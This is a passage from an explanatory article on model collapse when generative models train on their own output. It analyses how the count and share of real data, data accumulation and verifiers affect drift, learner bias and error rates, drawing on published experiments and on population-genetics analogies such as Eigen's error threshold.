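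No item in the pool can disappear, but rare items can still end up at the wrong frequency. Frequencies vary most when the loop adds one synthetic sample at a time. This process is known as Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. If an item has one copy in a large original dataset, its long-run frequency has a 9.5% chance of being less than a tenth of its starting frequency and a 5% chance of being more than triple it.

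Developers get this protection only if they keep the original data as well as recent synthetic data. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated loops that trained on output from only the last few models. Including more past models delayed collapse to a single word but did not prevent it. When each model instead drew its samples at random from the real data and the output of all earlier models, only one of 100 runs collapsed this way within 500 generations, even though each model trained on just ten samples.

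### How much synthetic data a fixed real set can bear

Seddik and colleagues also studied a loop in which each generation trains on the same N real samples plus n new ones from the latest model, and older synthetic data is discarded. The learner sets the probability of each next word in a given context to its frequency in the training data.

They conclude that the synthetic data should be exponentially smaller than the real data if later models are to stay close to the first. In an example with a vocabulary of 600 words and a million real samples for one context, their theorem guarantees that the word frequencies will differ from the first model's by less than 0.1 in total only when there are five or fewer synthetic samples.

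But the theorem gives a sufficient condition, and the true limit is far looser. Another of their theorems gives the loop's expected diversity exactly. As the number of synthetic samples goes to infinity, the share of the source's diversity that survives in the long run approaches

(1 − 1/N) · 2N/(2N + 1)

The first factor is the diversity lost by initially drawing N real samples. The second is the migration formula with N outside samples per generation, so reusing the same real samples protects their diversity as well as drawing new ones would. With 100 real samples, the loop keeps 98.5% of the source's diversity even with unlimited synthetic data.

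The same variance calculation gives a bound on how far the frequencies can move. In the example with a million real samples, the expected total difference from the first model stays below 0.02 for any number of synthetic samples. A learner that copies without bias therefore doesn't need to limit its synthetic data. However, reusing a fixed real set can never supply a word that the set lacks.

### When each batch contains some new real data

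In all these accumulating loops, real data arrive only at the start, so the error stays bounded but does not fall over generations. A web crawl, by contrast, brings in new human writing along with model output, often without labels to tell them apart. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study when such a loop converges on the truth.

The data come from a bell curve in any number of dimensions. The first model estimates the curve's mean and covariance (its spread) from real samples alone. In each later generation, the developer adds a new batch to the pool. Each sample in the batch comes from the true distribution with probability r_t, the batch's outside share, and otherwise from the current model. The developer then fits the next model to the whole pool, giving every sample equal weight.

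Let w_t be the new batch's weight, meaning the fraction of the enlarged pool that it makes up. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if

r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + …

grows without limit. Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of newly arrived real data. The mean, the covariance and the distribution as a whole all converge under this condition, and none of them does otherwise.

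The condition follows from how each batch changes the gap between the estimated mean and the true one. On average, the old data and the new synthetic samples both reproduce the current gap, while the new real samples have none. Adding the batch therefore multiplies the expected gap by 1 − r_t·w_t. Over many batches, the expected gap shrinks to zero only if the sum of the r_t·w_t grows without bound. Each batch also adds noise, but the total added is finite, and later real data reduce it too.

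With equal batches, w_t is roughly 1/t. Any constant outside share above zero then satisfies the criterion, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. The share can even fall to zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) works, but 1/√t falls too fast. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations of 100,000 generations, the errors kept falling with the first share and levelled off above zero with the second.

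This is more optimistic than *Strong Model Collapse* because, as in Bakshi and Chakraborty's loop, the synthetic data improve along with the model.

### What happens when most of each batch is synthetic

Convergence can be far too slow to be useful. With equal batches and a constant outside share r, the gap inherited from earlier models shrinks as 1/N^r, where N is the size of the pool, so its square shrinks as 1/N^(2r). The squared error from noise in the new data shrinks as 1/N. The slower of these two rates determines the overall rate, and they are equal when r is one half.

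If most of each batch is real, the squared error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, but stays larger by a constant factor. If most of each batch is synthetic, the error falls at a slower rate.

| Outside share of each batch | Squared error falls in proportion to | Growth in the pool needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 50% | ln(N)/N | slightly more than 2 times |
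| 25% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 10% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 5% | 1/N^0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1% | 1/N^0.02 | about 10^15 times |

A loop whose new data are 90% synthetic thus needs 32 times as much data to halve its error. One at 99% needs about 10^15 times as much, so it converges in theory but never will in practice. Amin and colleagues found that the rate also changes at one half when estimating the mean of almost any distribution, so this change does not depend on the data following a bell curve.

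The error can also rise before it falls. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, which started with 20 real samples and added batches of ten, this happened when more than about 65% of each batch was synthetic. At 90% synthetic, the error rose by 25% before falling.

Identifying the real samples and discarding the rest would help greatly in these conditions. When 90% to 95% of each batch was synthetic and the pool had reached a million samples, the real samples alone were worth about a thousand times as many samples as the mixed pool. When synthetic data are a minority, this advantage stays within a constant factor, however large the pool grows.

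### A test on CIFAR-10

Turgeman and Tirer ran the same kind of loop with a diffusion model. They trained the first model on 5,000 real photographs from CIFAR-10, then added eight batches of 5,000 images, which brought the pool to 45,000. Each batch mixed unused real photographs with the latest model's output in fixed proportions.

They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. The first model scored 33.8.

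| Outside share of each batch | FID with 15,000 images in the pool | FID with 45,000 images | FID from the same real images without the synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 17.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 25% | 27.0 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0% | never below 33.8 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every loop that received new real images improved on the first model, while the loop without them got worse by less and less. Synthetic images did much more harm when they were the majority. At an outside share of 25%, the final pool held 15,000 real images. Training on those alone would have given a score of 13.8, about half that of the model trained on all 45,000 images.

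The loop with an outside share of 25% stopped improving early, although the theorem predicts slow but continuing progress. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible. A persistent learner bias would have the same effect, since a constant outside share can limit such a bias but not remove it. The experiment also used only one random seed, and the researchers changed the training procedure for the 25% loop from the fourth generation onwards, so the difference between the 25% and 75% loops may partly reflect factors other than the outside share.

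### A fixed outside count in a growing pool

Turgeman and Tirer state their criterion in terms of shares, but it also has a consequence for counts. The derivation that follows is not in their paper. Suppose every generation adds the same number of outside samples, m, along with any number of synthetic ones. The outside share of the batch is m divided by the batch size, and the batch's weight is the batch size divided by N_t, the size of the pool. The batch size cancels when we multiply them, so the criterion becomes whether

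m/N₁ + m/N₂ + m/N₃ + …

grows without limit. It does if the pool grows by a constant amount each generation, but not if the pool doubles.

For example, if a loop starts with 1,000 real samples, receives ten more at each generation, and doubles its pool every time, the terms are 10/2,000, 10/4,000, 10/8,000 and so on, and their sum is 0.01. All the outside data that ever arrive will close only about 1% of the first model's gap. After a hundred generations, the loop has received another 1,000 real samples, which would halve the squared error of a model trained on real data alone but have almost no effect on the loop.

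If the pool grows by 1,000 samples per generation instead, the loop converges. But only 1% of each batch is outside data, so halving the error still takes about 10^15 times as much data.

This is consistent with the rule that a fixed outside count is enough for an unbiased loop under replacement. That rule concerns bounded error, which an accumulating loop achieves with no new outside data. Convergence depends on how fast the pool grows, and a fixed count is not enough even when the pool grows in proportion to t². If the pool keeps doubling, the outside count must grow almost as fast as the pool.

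Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens to train the first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. If such growth came mainly from synthetic text while the supply of new human text stayed constant, new human text would soon stop improving the loop in this model of self-training.

### What better methods can recover

These slow rates result partly from treating all samples alike. Kanabar and Gastpar study how well the best possible method could do if it knew the outside share of each batch but not which samples were real. They measure its worst-case error over all possible true distributions.

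Such a method can use a simple correction. On average, the frequencies in a new batch are r times the true frequencies plus 1 − r times the previous model's. The developer knows the previous model, so she can subtract its part and divide the remainder by r. This gives an unbiased estimate of the truth but multiplies the variance of the noise by 1/r². A batch of n samples is then about as informative as r²n real samples, compared with rn if the real ones were labelled.

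In a batch of a million samples with an outside share of 1%, the 10,000 real samples are about as useful as 100 if the developer cannot identify them. This loss is large, but it is the same for every batch, so halving the squared error still takes only about twice as much data, not 10^15 times as much. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that, as long as the outside share stays above some constant, the best method's error is within a constant factor of what it would be if the real samples were labeled.

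As the outside share falls towards zero, the disadvantage of lacking labels grows without limit. For instance, if each generation adds the same number of real samples while the batch size grows in proportion to √t, the error falls as 1/t with labels, but no method without them does better than about 1/√t, provided that earlier generations also used good estimates. When the share falls faster than this, Kanabar and Gastpar's upper and lower bounds no longer match, and the best possible rate is unknown.

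Amin and colleagues found a similar difference in classification, where a learner assigns each example to one of two categories. The usual method chooses the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. They showed that repeating this on a growing mixed pool can leave the error permanently above zero if more than half of the new labels are synthetic.

In their example, a rare case appears about once per batch. The chance that the first batch misses it is at most about 37%, and if that happens, the first model has to guess its category. If the guess is wrong, later batches contain both the model's wrong labels and correct ones from outside, and the learner follows the majority. The chance that the correct labels never catch up is at least 80% when 90% of new labels are synthetic, and at least 20% when 60% are.

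A different method avoids the trap at any outside share above zero. If an example's label disagrees with the previous model's prediction, the label must have come from outside, because the model would have given its own answer. The learner can therefore use disagreements to find where the previous model was wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that the error falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√t. They assume that outside labels are always correct, and they ignore how much computation the method needs.

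Both methods require access to the model that produced the synthetic data. A developer has that access in a loop she runs herself, but web text comes from many models owned by different companies. For web text, she would have to rely on labels or detection, or accept the slower rates of a mixed pool.

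## Measured effects of real data in trained models

If sampling noise is the main problem, the number of real samples in each generation should determine how much a self-training loop degrades, whereas their share of the training set should matter more if the problem is learner bias. Experiments on trained models rarely separate the effects of number and share, because researchers usually fix the size of the training set, so doubling the share of real data also doubles the number of real samples. However, drift from sampling noise is slow in large training sets and reduces variety, so a loop with a large training set probably has a biased learner if it deteriorates within a few generations or its output spreads out.

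### Early loops with some real data

In the run by Shumailov and colleagues that degraded only slightly, each generation of OPT-125m received a random tenth of wikitext2, about 200,000 words or more than 3,000 blocks of 64 tokens. With that many outside samples, the migration formula predicts a loss of about 0.02% of the source's diversity. Sampling noise would have done little harm even without them, since drift among more than 30,000 blocks removes only about 0.03% of diversity in nine generations. It would affect rare phrases more than this average suggests, but learner bias, probably from beam search, is more likely than sampling noise to have caused most of the 20 to 28 point rise in perplexity in the models trained without real text.

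It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the real text, because the models that received it trained for ten passes over their data and the models without it trained for five.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied loops in which each generation trains on a new batch of real data along with synthetic data. These loops settled at a steady level instead of collapsing. Reusing the original real data without adding any new real data only delayed the decline. A limited amount of synthetic data could improve the models beyond what the fresh real data achieved alone, but too much made them worse. For a learner that averages unbiased samples, extra synthetic samples can cut the error by up to half and never increase it, no matter how many are added. The harm from too much synthetic data therefore suggests that bias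 contributed.

### Replacing, keeping and subsampling data

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran the same loops under replacement, accumulation, and the hybrid rule, which trains each model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. The hybrid represents a developer whose computing budget does not grow with the supply of data.

Their largest models were Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and responses from Nvidia, and ran the loop for ten generations with about 12,500 examples in each. Under replacement, the loss on real test data, which measures how poorly a model predicts that data, rose for all three sizes. Under accumulation, every model trained on the same 12,500 real examples, and the loss stayed stable even though those examples made up only a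 tenth of the training set by the tenth generation.

This contrast does not identify the cause, because accumulating data both limits sampling noise and slows the build-up of bias. Two simpler learners in the same study separate these effects better.

The first learner fits a bell curve to the data. Over 100 generations of replacement, its fitted mean wandered away and its fitted variance shrank towards zero. Under accumulation both settled, and Kazdan and colleagues derived where. With n samples per generation, the expected variance approaches the true variance multiplied by

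sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

This is 84% for n = 10, 98.4% for n = 100 and 99.8% for n = 1,000. The missing part is close to 1.645/n, which is also the limit for the error of an accumulating average. It equals the expected squared error of the mean, so the width the curve loses becomes uncertainty about its position. This learner has no bias, so all of these effects come from sampling noise.

The second learner, a kernel density estimator, places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. The bumps blur the data slightly, which is a learner bias. If their width is fixed and one round of blurring adds one unit of variance, then 100 generations of replacement add 100 units, while 100 generations of accumulation add 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 units. This sum grows without limit as generations are added, so keeping old data slows the blurring but doesn't stop it. Kazdan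 and colleagues prove that the variance stays finite if the bumps narrow as the dataset grows, which is how statisticians normally set them. In some of the tests, synthetic data reduced the loss at first by filling gaps between the real points.

Under the third rule, the loss rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. This pattern held for instruction tuning, for language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, and for three statistical learners. At generation t, about one in t training examples is real, so the number and share of real examples both keep falling.

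Sampling noise alone can produce such a plateau. When a learner estimates an average, each new batch now contains noise from both choosing the training sample and generating the batch. The batch's weight in the pool still shrinks as 1/t, so the squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's, compared with 1.6 times under full accumulation. Real samples become scarce in each training set, but the older synthetic data preserve much of what earlier models learned from them.

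### Count or share in a single round

Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training data matters more. They fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter Gemma model on HelpSteer2 and had it write 100,000 responses, of which 55,000 were short enough to use. They then trained the original model on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones.

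The number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and their share of the training data explained 34%. Each predictor added significant information beyond the other. The comparison used 1/√n for the number of examples n and the logarithm of the share, so the gap between the two percentages depends partly on those transformations, as well as on the range of mixtures tested.

Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. When there were more, adding synthetic examples almost always raised the loss, and some datasets of only real examples did better than mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

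The higher figure for the count doesn't support the migration rule, because the experiment has only one round of training and so involves no drift between generations. More real examples improve a model in any ordinary training run. The experiment does show that the main source of error changes with the amount of real data. When real data are scarce, synthetic examples reduce the noise in what the model learns. They may also pass on information that the small real sets lack, because the model that wrote them had trained on HelpSteer2 itself. When real data are plentiful, there is less noise to remove, and the harm from the systematic difference between real and synthetic responses outweighs the benefit of the extra examples.

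In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) report an image experiment that happens to keep the number of real training images almost constant. They trained a diffusion model on 32,768 real CIFAR-10 photographs and had it generate 10,000 images. They pooled these with the original photographs and 10,000 unused real ones, then trained a second model on 40,000 images drawn at random from the pool. On average, a sample like this contains about 32,400 real images and 7,600 synthetic ones.

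The second model therefore had nearly as many real images as the first, but its real share was 81% instead of 100%. Its FID was 30.8, compared with 28.0 for the first model (lower is better). Adding synthetic images to almost the same number of real ones made the result worse, in line with Turgeman and Tirer's test on pooled CIFAR-10 images. But the difference is small and comes from a single comparison.

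### Image models over many generations

In the same study, Shi and colleagues ran replacement loops that differed only in the number of real photographs they started with, from 1,024 to 32,768. They trained every model from scratch on the previous model's output and measured the average distance between each generated image and its nearest neighbour in the training set. This distance fell almost exponentially, which means the models increasingly copied their training images. It fell more slowly in loops that started with more photographs.

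Sampling noise explains the smallest loops well. With 1,024 images, the models copied their training set from the first generation onwards. If each generation copies images at random from the previous one, about 84% of the originals are gone by the tenth generation. The generated images fit this pattern. They stayed sharp and their overall variance hardly fell, but duplicates multiplied and parts of the original set disappeared.

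In the largest loop, by contrast, the first models generated new images, and copying became dominant only after several generations, while quality also declined. Exact copying cannot explain that change. Shi and colleagues list small datasets, errors in training and sampling, and model bias as possible causes, but leave the question open.

They also ran loops that kept all the old data but trained on a sample of fixed size. In one of these, FID reached 75.7 by the eighth generation when they chose each sample at random, but only 44.7 when they chose it for variety. Part of the benefit probably came from a larger share of real images, which choosing for variety favoured. In a loop trained on faces, it made the eighth training set 65% real, compared with 12.5% for a random sample.

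Gilestro tested how much real data his image autoencoder, the learner that sharpens its training data, needed to avoid degeneration. The data included thirty kinds of handwritten digit (the ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. Without real data, only one kind was left after fifteen generations. All thirty remained when about 10% of each generation's data were real. He repeated the experiment four times.

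Gilestro compares this 10% with the 5% that his exact copier needed and attributes the difference to the autoencoder's bias. A biased model plausibly needs more real data, but the two figures measure different outcomes. The 5% preserved 95% of diversity in a loop with 200 inherited samples, while the 10% kept thirty kinds present. Presence is also a lenient test, because a model could pass it while generating the rare kinds far too seldom. If a tenth of the training data is a fair sample of real digits, every kind keeps on average at least a tenth of its true frequency in the training set, however rarely the autoencoder generates it.

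Diffusion models can also fail by generating increasingly spread-out samples. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model for 20 generations on points from five clusters in ten dimensions. With 10% outside data, the generated points gradually dispersed. With 50%, they spread moderately but kept their structure, and with 90% they remained stable. Results on Fashion-MNIST images were similar.

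Their theory explains why the share matters here. They measure how far the model's distribution has moved from the source by the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between the two. When each generation's error is small and the errors have a finite sum, an error made k generations ago contributes to the current divergence with a weight of about

(1 − r)^(2k)

where r is the outside share. The table works out what this implies.

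| Outside share r | Weight of an error made five generations ago | Sum of the weights of all past errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | under 0.0001% | 1.01 |

A model trained with little outside data carries errors from many generations, while one trained with a 90% share carries almost only the latest generation's errors. The theory gives the weights on these errors only up to constant factors and also includes a fixed bias term, so the weights describe how quickly an error fades but not its exact size.

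In this theory, errors can come from finite samples as well as from the learner. Drift from finite sampling narrows a distribution, but here the distribution spread out over 20 generations. That looks more like the smoothing bias of the kernel estimator, diluted by fresh data in each round.

### Language models that inherit their weights

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared starting each generation from the same base model with starting it from the previous generation's model, using OPT-125m over 50 generations. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from software documentation, had the current model continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations alone. The training text therefore contained no real data in any run they report.

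The model answered the same prompts at each generation. A separate, fixed network converted each answer into 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how much space the answers filled. Their measure is a logarithm summed over 384 directions, so dividing a change in it by 384 and undoing the logarithm gives the change in a typical direction. The table shows this change and two simpler measures of repetition.

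| Measure | At the start | After 50 generations, restarting from the base model | After 50 generations, inheriting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers in a typical direction | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | 72–73% | 33% | 25% |
| Chance that two randomly chosen phrases match | 0.01% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

The last row is 1 − H, where H is phrase diversity. Both loops became more repetitive, but the loop that inherited weights became much more so.

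Gu and colleagues describe the restarted loop as contracting gradually, but in their figures the spread had already fallen to about 70% by the fifth generation and fluctuated without a clear trend after the eighth. Restarting from the base model may have stopped the decline. The model's weights contain what it learned from human text before the loop began, so each restart brings that outside information back, even though no real text enters the training set.

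The loop with inherited weights lacked that anchor, but it also trained for much longer. Each generation made five passes over its data, so by the fiftieth generation the inherited weights had been trained for 250 passes and the restarted weights for five. Some of the damage may come from this prolonged training on a tiny dataset. The measurements were also erratic, with the spread in a typical direction going from 3% to 45% and back to about 3% between generations 34 and 36.

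Learner bias fits the early decline better than sampling noise does. With 1,000 samples per generation, sampling noise would remove only about 5% of overall diversity in 50 generations. The models also generated text with a method that discards the least likely continuations, about 5% of the total probability at each step, so they under-produced rare text in every generation.

In one language-model loop in Gilestro's study, real data did not prevent collapse. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for six generations, giving each one 300 real examples of a new skill and 150 examples of older skills. After each generation, he averaged the model's weights with those of a model from another lineage. Accuracy across all the skills ended at 27% when the older examples were real and at 31% when the models had written them. Lineages that never averaged their weights reached 80%. The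 repeated averaging caused the collapse, rather than sampling noise or a bias in copying data.

### The experiments side by side

The next table gives the count and share of real data in each training set. Where researchers reported only a share, this is noted in the count column.

| Experiment | Model and data | Generations | Real count | Real share | Result | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
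| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125m, wikitext2 | 9 | 0, or about 200,000 words | 0% or about 10% | 20–28 points of perplexity lost, or slight degradation | Learner bias |
| Kazdan and colleagues, replacement | Gemma 2, HelpSteer2 | 10 | 12,500 at first, then 0 | 100%, then 0% | Loss rises | Noise or bias |
| Kazdan and colleagues, accumulation | Gemma 2, HelpSteer2 | 10 | The same 12,500 | Falls to 10% | Loss stable | Noise or bias |
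| Kazdan and colleagues, mixtures | Gemma 2 2B, HelpSteer2 | 1 | 128 to 12,000 | About 1% to 100% | Synthetic data help only when real data are scarce | Noise, then bias |
| Shi and colleagues, replacement | Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | About 20 | 1,024 to 32,768 at first, then 0 | 100%, then 0% | Models copy their training images, later in larger loops | Noise in the smallest loops, unclear in the largest |
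| Shi and colleagues, pooled data | Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 32,768 or about 32,400 | 100% or 81% | FID 28.0 or 30.8 | Learner bias |
| Gilestro, digits | Autoencoder, MNIST | 15 | Reported as a share | 0% or about 10% | 1 or 30 kinds survive | Learner bias |
| Khelifa and colleagues | Diffusion model, five clusters | 20 | Reported as a share | 10%, 50% or 90% | Disperses, spreads moderately, or stays stable | Learner bias |
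| Gu and colleagues | OPT-125m, software documentation | 50 | 0 | 0% | Spread falls to 67%, or to 2% with inherited weights | Learner bias, perhaps overtraining |
| Gilestro, merged models | Qwen2.5 1.5B, six skills | 6 | 300 or 450 | 67% or 100% | Accuracy falls to 31% or 27% | Neither |

Bias is more common than sampling noise, particularly in neural networks with thousands of training examples. For loops that train such networks, a rule based only on the number of real samples is likely to be too optimistic. The clearest cases of sampling noise are the bell curve and the image models that copied about a thousand pictures.

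The table does not establish a general minimum share of outside data. A 10% share preserved thirty kinds of digit in one test but did not stop a diffusion model's output from dispersing in another. The two tests used different learners and different definitions of success.

### From small loops to frontier training

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on only 12,500 new examples per generation. The training set in *SIGMA* held 64,000 tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. At 15 trillion tokens, sampling noise in common patterns would be negligible. Bias might remain, although better models may copy more faithfully. These experiments do not measure how bias changes with model size. Most of the language-model loops also fine-tuned a pretrained model, which already contained far more human knowledge than the loop could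 add or remove in a few rounds.

A short run can miss a slow failure. If a bias enlarges a gap by 1% per generation, the gap grows by only about 10% in ten generations, which a test of average loss would probably not detect. How much this matters depends on what counts as a generation. Releasing ten successive flagship models would take years, but an automated system that repeatedly retrains itself could complete ten rounds much sooner.

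In the OPT-125m experiments of both Shumailov and Gu, every generation continued fixed passages that people had written, which limited how far the range of topics could shrink. A loop that also wrote its own prompts might lose whole subjects, a loss that fixed prompts hide. In *SIGMA*'s restarted loop, answers to creative prompts tended to contract more than answers to factual ones, so testing only factual questions would have understated the damage.

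Some of the simplifications make the experiments too pessimistic. Kazdan and colleagues note that their loops ignore data quality, whereas developers filter their training data heavily. They expect the web to keep gaining human writing alongside the output of many models, and conclude that collapse is unlikely. Their results support this conclusion if collapse means that a model becomes useless. The results are weaker evidence that models will learn as well from the mixture as from the human writing alone, since synthetic data usually raised the loss once real examples were plentiful.

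A loop that kept the number of real samples fixed while increasing the number of synthetic ones would distinguish sampling noise from learner bias better than any loop in the table. For example, researchers could use 1,000 real samples per generation and compare training sets of 10,000 and 1,000,000 samples over several dozen generations. The larger set should do about as well as the smaller one if sampling noise dominates, and worse if learner bias does.

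## Mutation against selection: how far checking can replace outside data

Drift and learner bias change how often a model gives answers that were already in its training data. Models also make new mistakes, such as a wrong date or a proof with a missing step, and the next generation learns from those too. To limit this, developers often check the output before training on it. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects model output, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. A loop with a good enough verifier might need no outside data at all.

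In genetic terms, the new mistakes are mutations and the verifier is selection.

### The balance between new errors and checking

Suppose a fraction q of a model's answers are wrong. The verifier discards a fraction s of the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones. The next model learns from what remains, but it turns a fraction u of the right answers into wrong ones. Its share of right answers is then

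(1 − q)(1 − u) / (1 − sq)

This equals the old share, 1 − q, when sq = u. Errors therefore settle at

q = u/s

With u = 0.01 and s = 0.1, 10% of the answers are wrong in the long run. That is ten times the rate of new mistakes, because each mistake lasts about ten generations before the verifier catches it. Without a verifier, half the answers would be wrong after 69 generations, and nearly all of them eventually.

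Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance. It explains why harmful gene variants persist even though selection keeps removing them. In 1935, J. B. S. Haldane used it to estimate how often the haemophilia mutation arises, based on how common the disease was and how few children affected men had.

Outside data can also limit errors. If a share r of each training set is error-free outside data, and nobody checks the rest, errors settle at u/[1 − (1 − r)(1 − u)]. Setting the two results equal gives the outside share that limits errors as much as a given verifier does. The table lists these shares for u = 0.01.

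| Wrong answers the verifier catches | Errors in the long run | Outside share with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 49% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 90% |

A verifier that catches half of all mistakes protects against this kind of error as well as making half the training set outside data. Running a test suite is usually far cheaper than collecting that much human work, so the case for checking is strong.

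The first row shows that a verifier that catches mistakes no faster than the model makes them cannot stop right answers from eventually disappearing, while any share of outside data above zero keeps some of them. Checking multiplies the frequency of right answers relative to wrong ones, so it cannot restore them once they are gone, whereas outside data add them directly.

### Eigen's error threshold

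*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) describes this limit with two competing types. Each has a replacement rate, the number of accurate copies it leaves per generation. The better type persists only while its replacement rate is higher. If it makes more copies but too many of them contain errors, the inferior type displaces it.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found in 1971 that this limit becomes severe for long sequences. Suppose the best sequence has L symbols and leaves σ copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves. If each symbol has a chance u of being wrong, a whole copy is correct with probability (1 − u)^L. The best sequence persists only if

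σ(1 − u)^L > 1

For L = 1,000 and σ = 10, u must be below about 0.0023. The next table shows what happens as u approaches this value, assuming that mutants never mutate back into the best sequence.

| Errors per symbol | Copies with no error | Long-run frequency of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 30% |
| 0.002 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.0023 or more | 10% or less | 0% |

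The largest tolerable error rate is roughly ln(σ)/L. Doubling the length L halves it, but raising the selection strength σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it, so stronger selection is an inefficient way to protect long sequences. According to *Viruses in astrobiology*, RNA viruses make between one error per million nucleotides copied and one per ten thousand. For a genome of 10,000 nucleotides with σ = 10, the formula gives a limit of 0.00023 errors per nucleotide, just over twice the top of that range.

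A larger population barely moves the threshold. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* stresses that the threshold exists even in an infinite population, unlike losses from drift. Bull and colleagues also distinguish crossing the threshold from extinction, because the population carries on with types that are less fit but survive copying better. A self-training loop past such a threshold would likewise keep producing fluent output, but its answers would be short and simple instead of long and exact.

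### Where the comparison with model output breaks down

The mapping works best for long outputs that one mistake can ruin, such as a formal proof. If a model has a 0.0023 probability of error at each of 1,000 steps, one attempt in ten is valid. If that probability rises to 0.01, about one attempt in 23,000 is valid. A perfect verifier makes σ infinite, so no threshold applies, but the loop still has to generate a valid proof before the verifier can accept it.

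A language model differs from a genome in other respects. It learns from many examples at once, so scattered mistakes can cancel out, whereas a gene copied from one faulty parent keeps the fault. Many texts can also express the same right answer. And a model can work out a right answer that was missing from its training data, which corresponds to back mutation, the return of a mutant to the original type. Bull and colleagues show that any back mutation removes the strict threshold, though a very small amount leaves the outcome almost unchanged.

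The threshold also depends on how fitness varies between sequences. Most studies assume one best sequence and treat all others as equally inferior, and *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* notes that the threshold appears only under some patterns of fitness. Eigen's formula therefore cannot give an error limit for a real model, but it does explain why checking has to become more effective, or errors rarer, as the material a loop must preserve gets longer.

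### How good a verifier has to be

Real verifiers reject some right answers as well as accepting some wrong ones. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how much of this a learner can tolerate. In their theory, a simple classifier trains once on unlimited examples that a model has labelled and a verifier has filtered. The verifier accepts a fraction φ of the right labels and ψ of the wrong ones. The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

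1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The formula gives the point at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. The classifier in effect follows the majority of those labels, so above that point it learns the exact opposite of the truth. The limits below assume that the verifier accepts every correct label.

| Wrong labels the verifier accepts | Largest tolerable share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| all | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
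| 10% | 91% |
| none | 100% |

The ratio φ/ψ corresponds to Eigen's σ. In the first row, a learner that pools examples can recover the truth even when 40% of its unchecked labels are wrong.

This holds only if the mistakes are scattered across questions. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores that a real model's mistakes depend on the question. If a verifier accepts wrong answers to one kind of question, most of the answers it keeps for that kind can be wrong, even if wrong answers are rare overall.

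Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that predicted the eigenvalues of small matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, the best candidate was that accurate for 60% of the matrices. But the model was poor at picking out its accurate candidates, since the one it rated most probable was within 1% for only 19% of the matrices.

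They then trained new models on its output. A model trained on ten million unchecked examples, fifty times the original training set, was worse than the one that had generated them. Selecting examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model overtook the old one when the formula's limit reached about 65%, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts just over half of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe this limit as close to the old model's error rate, but the error rate was about 80%, so the task required a less strict verifier than the theory predicted.

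A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a second test, Llama-2 wrote summaries of news articles, and a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected some of them for training. This worked about as well as selecting at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Selection by Llama-2 itself worked better. Feng and colleagues attribute its success partly to the larger pool of articles, which added new information even though the summaries were synthetic.

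The best selection method compared each synthetic summary with a professional's summary. Training on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries beat training on all the human ones. But this verifier needed a human summary for every article, so it used outside data without adding them to the training set.

### A loop learns what its verifier knows

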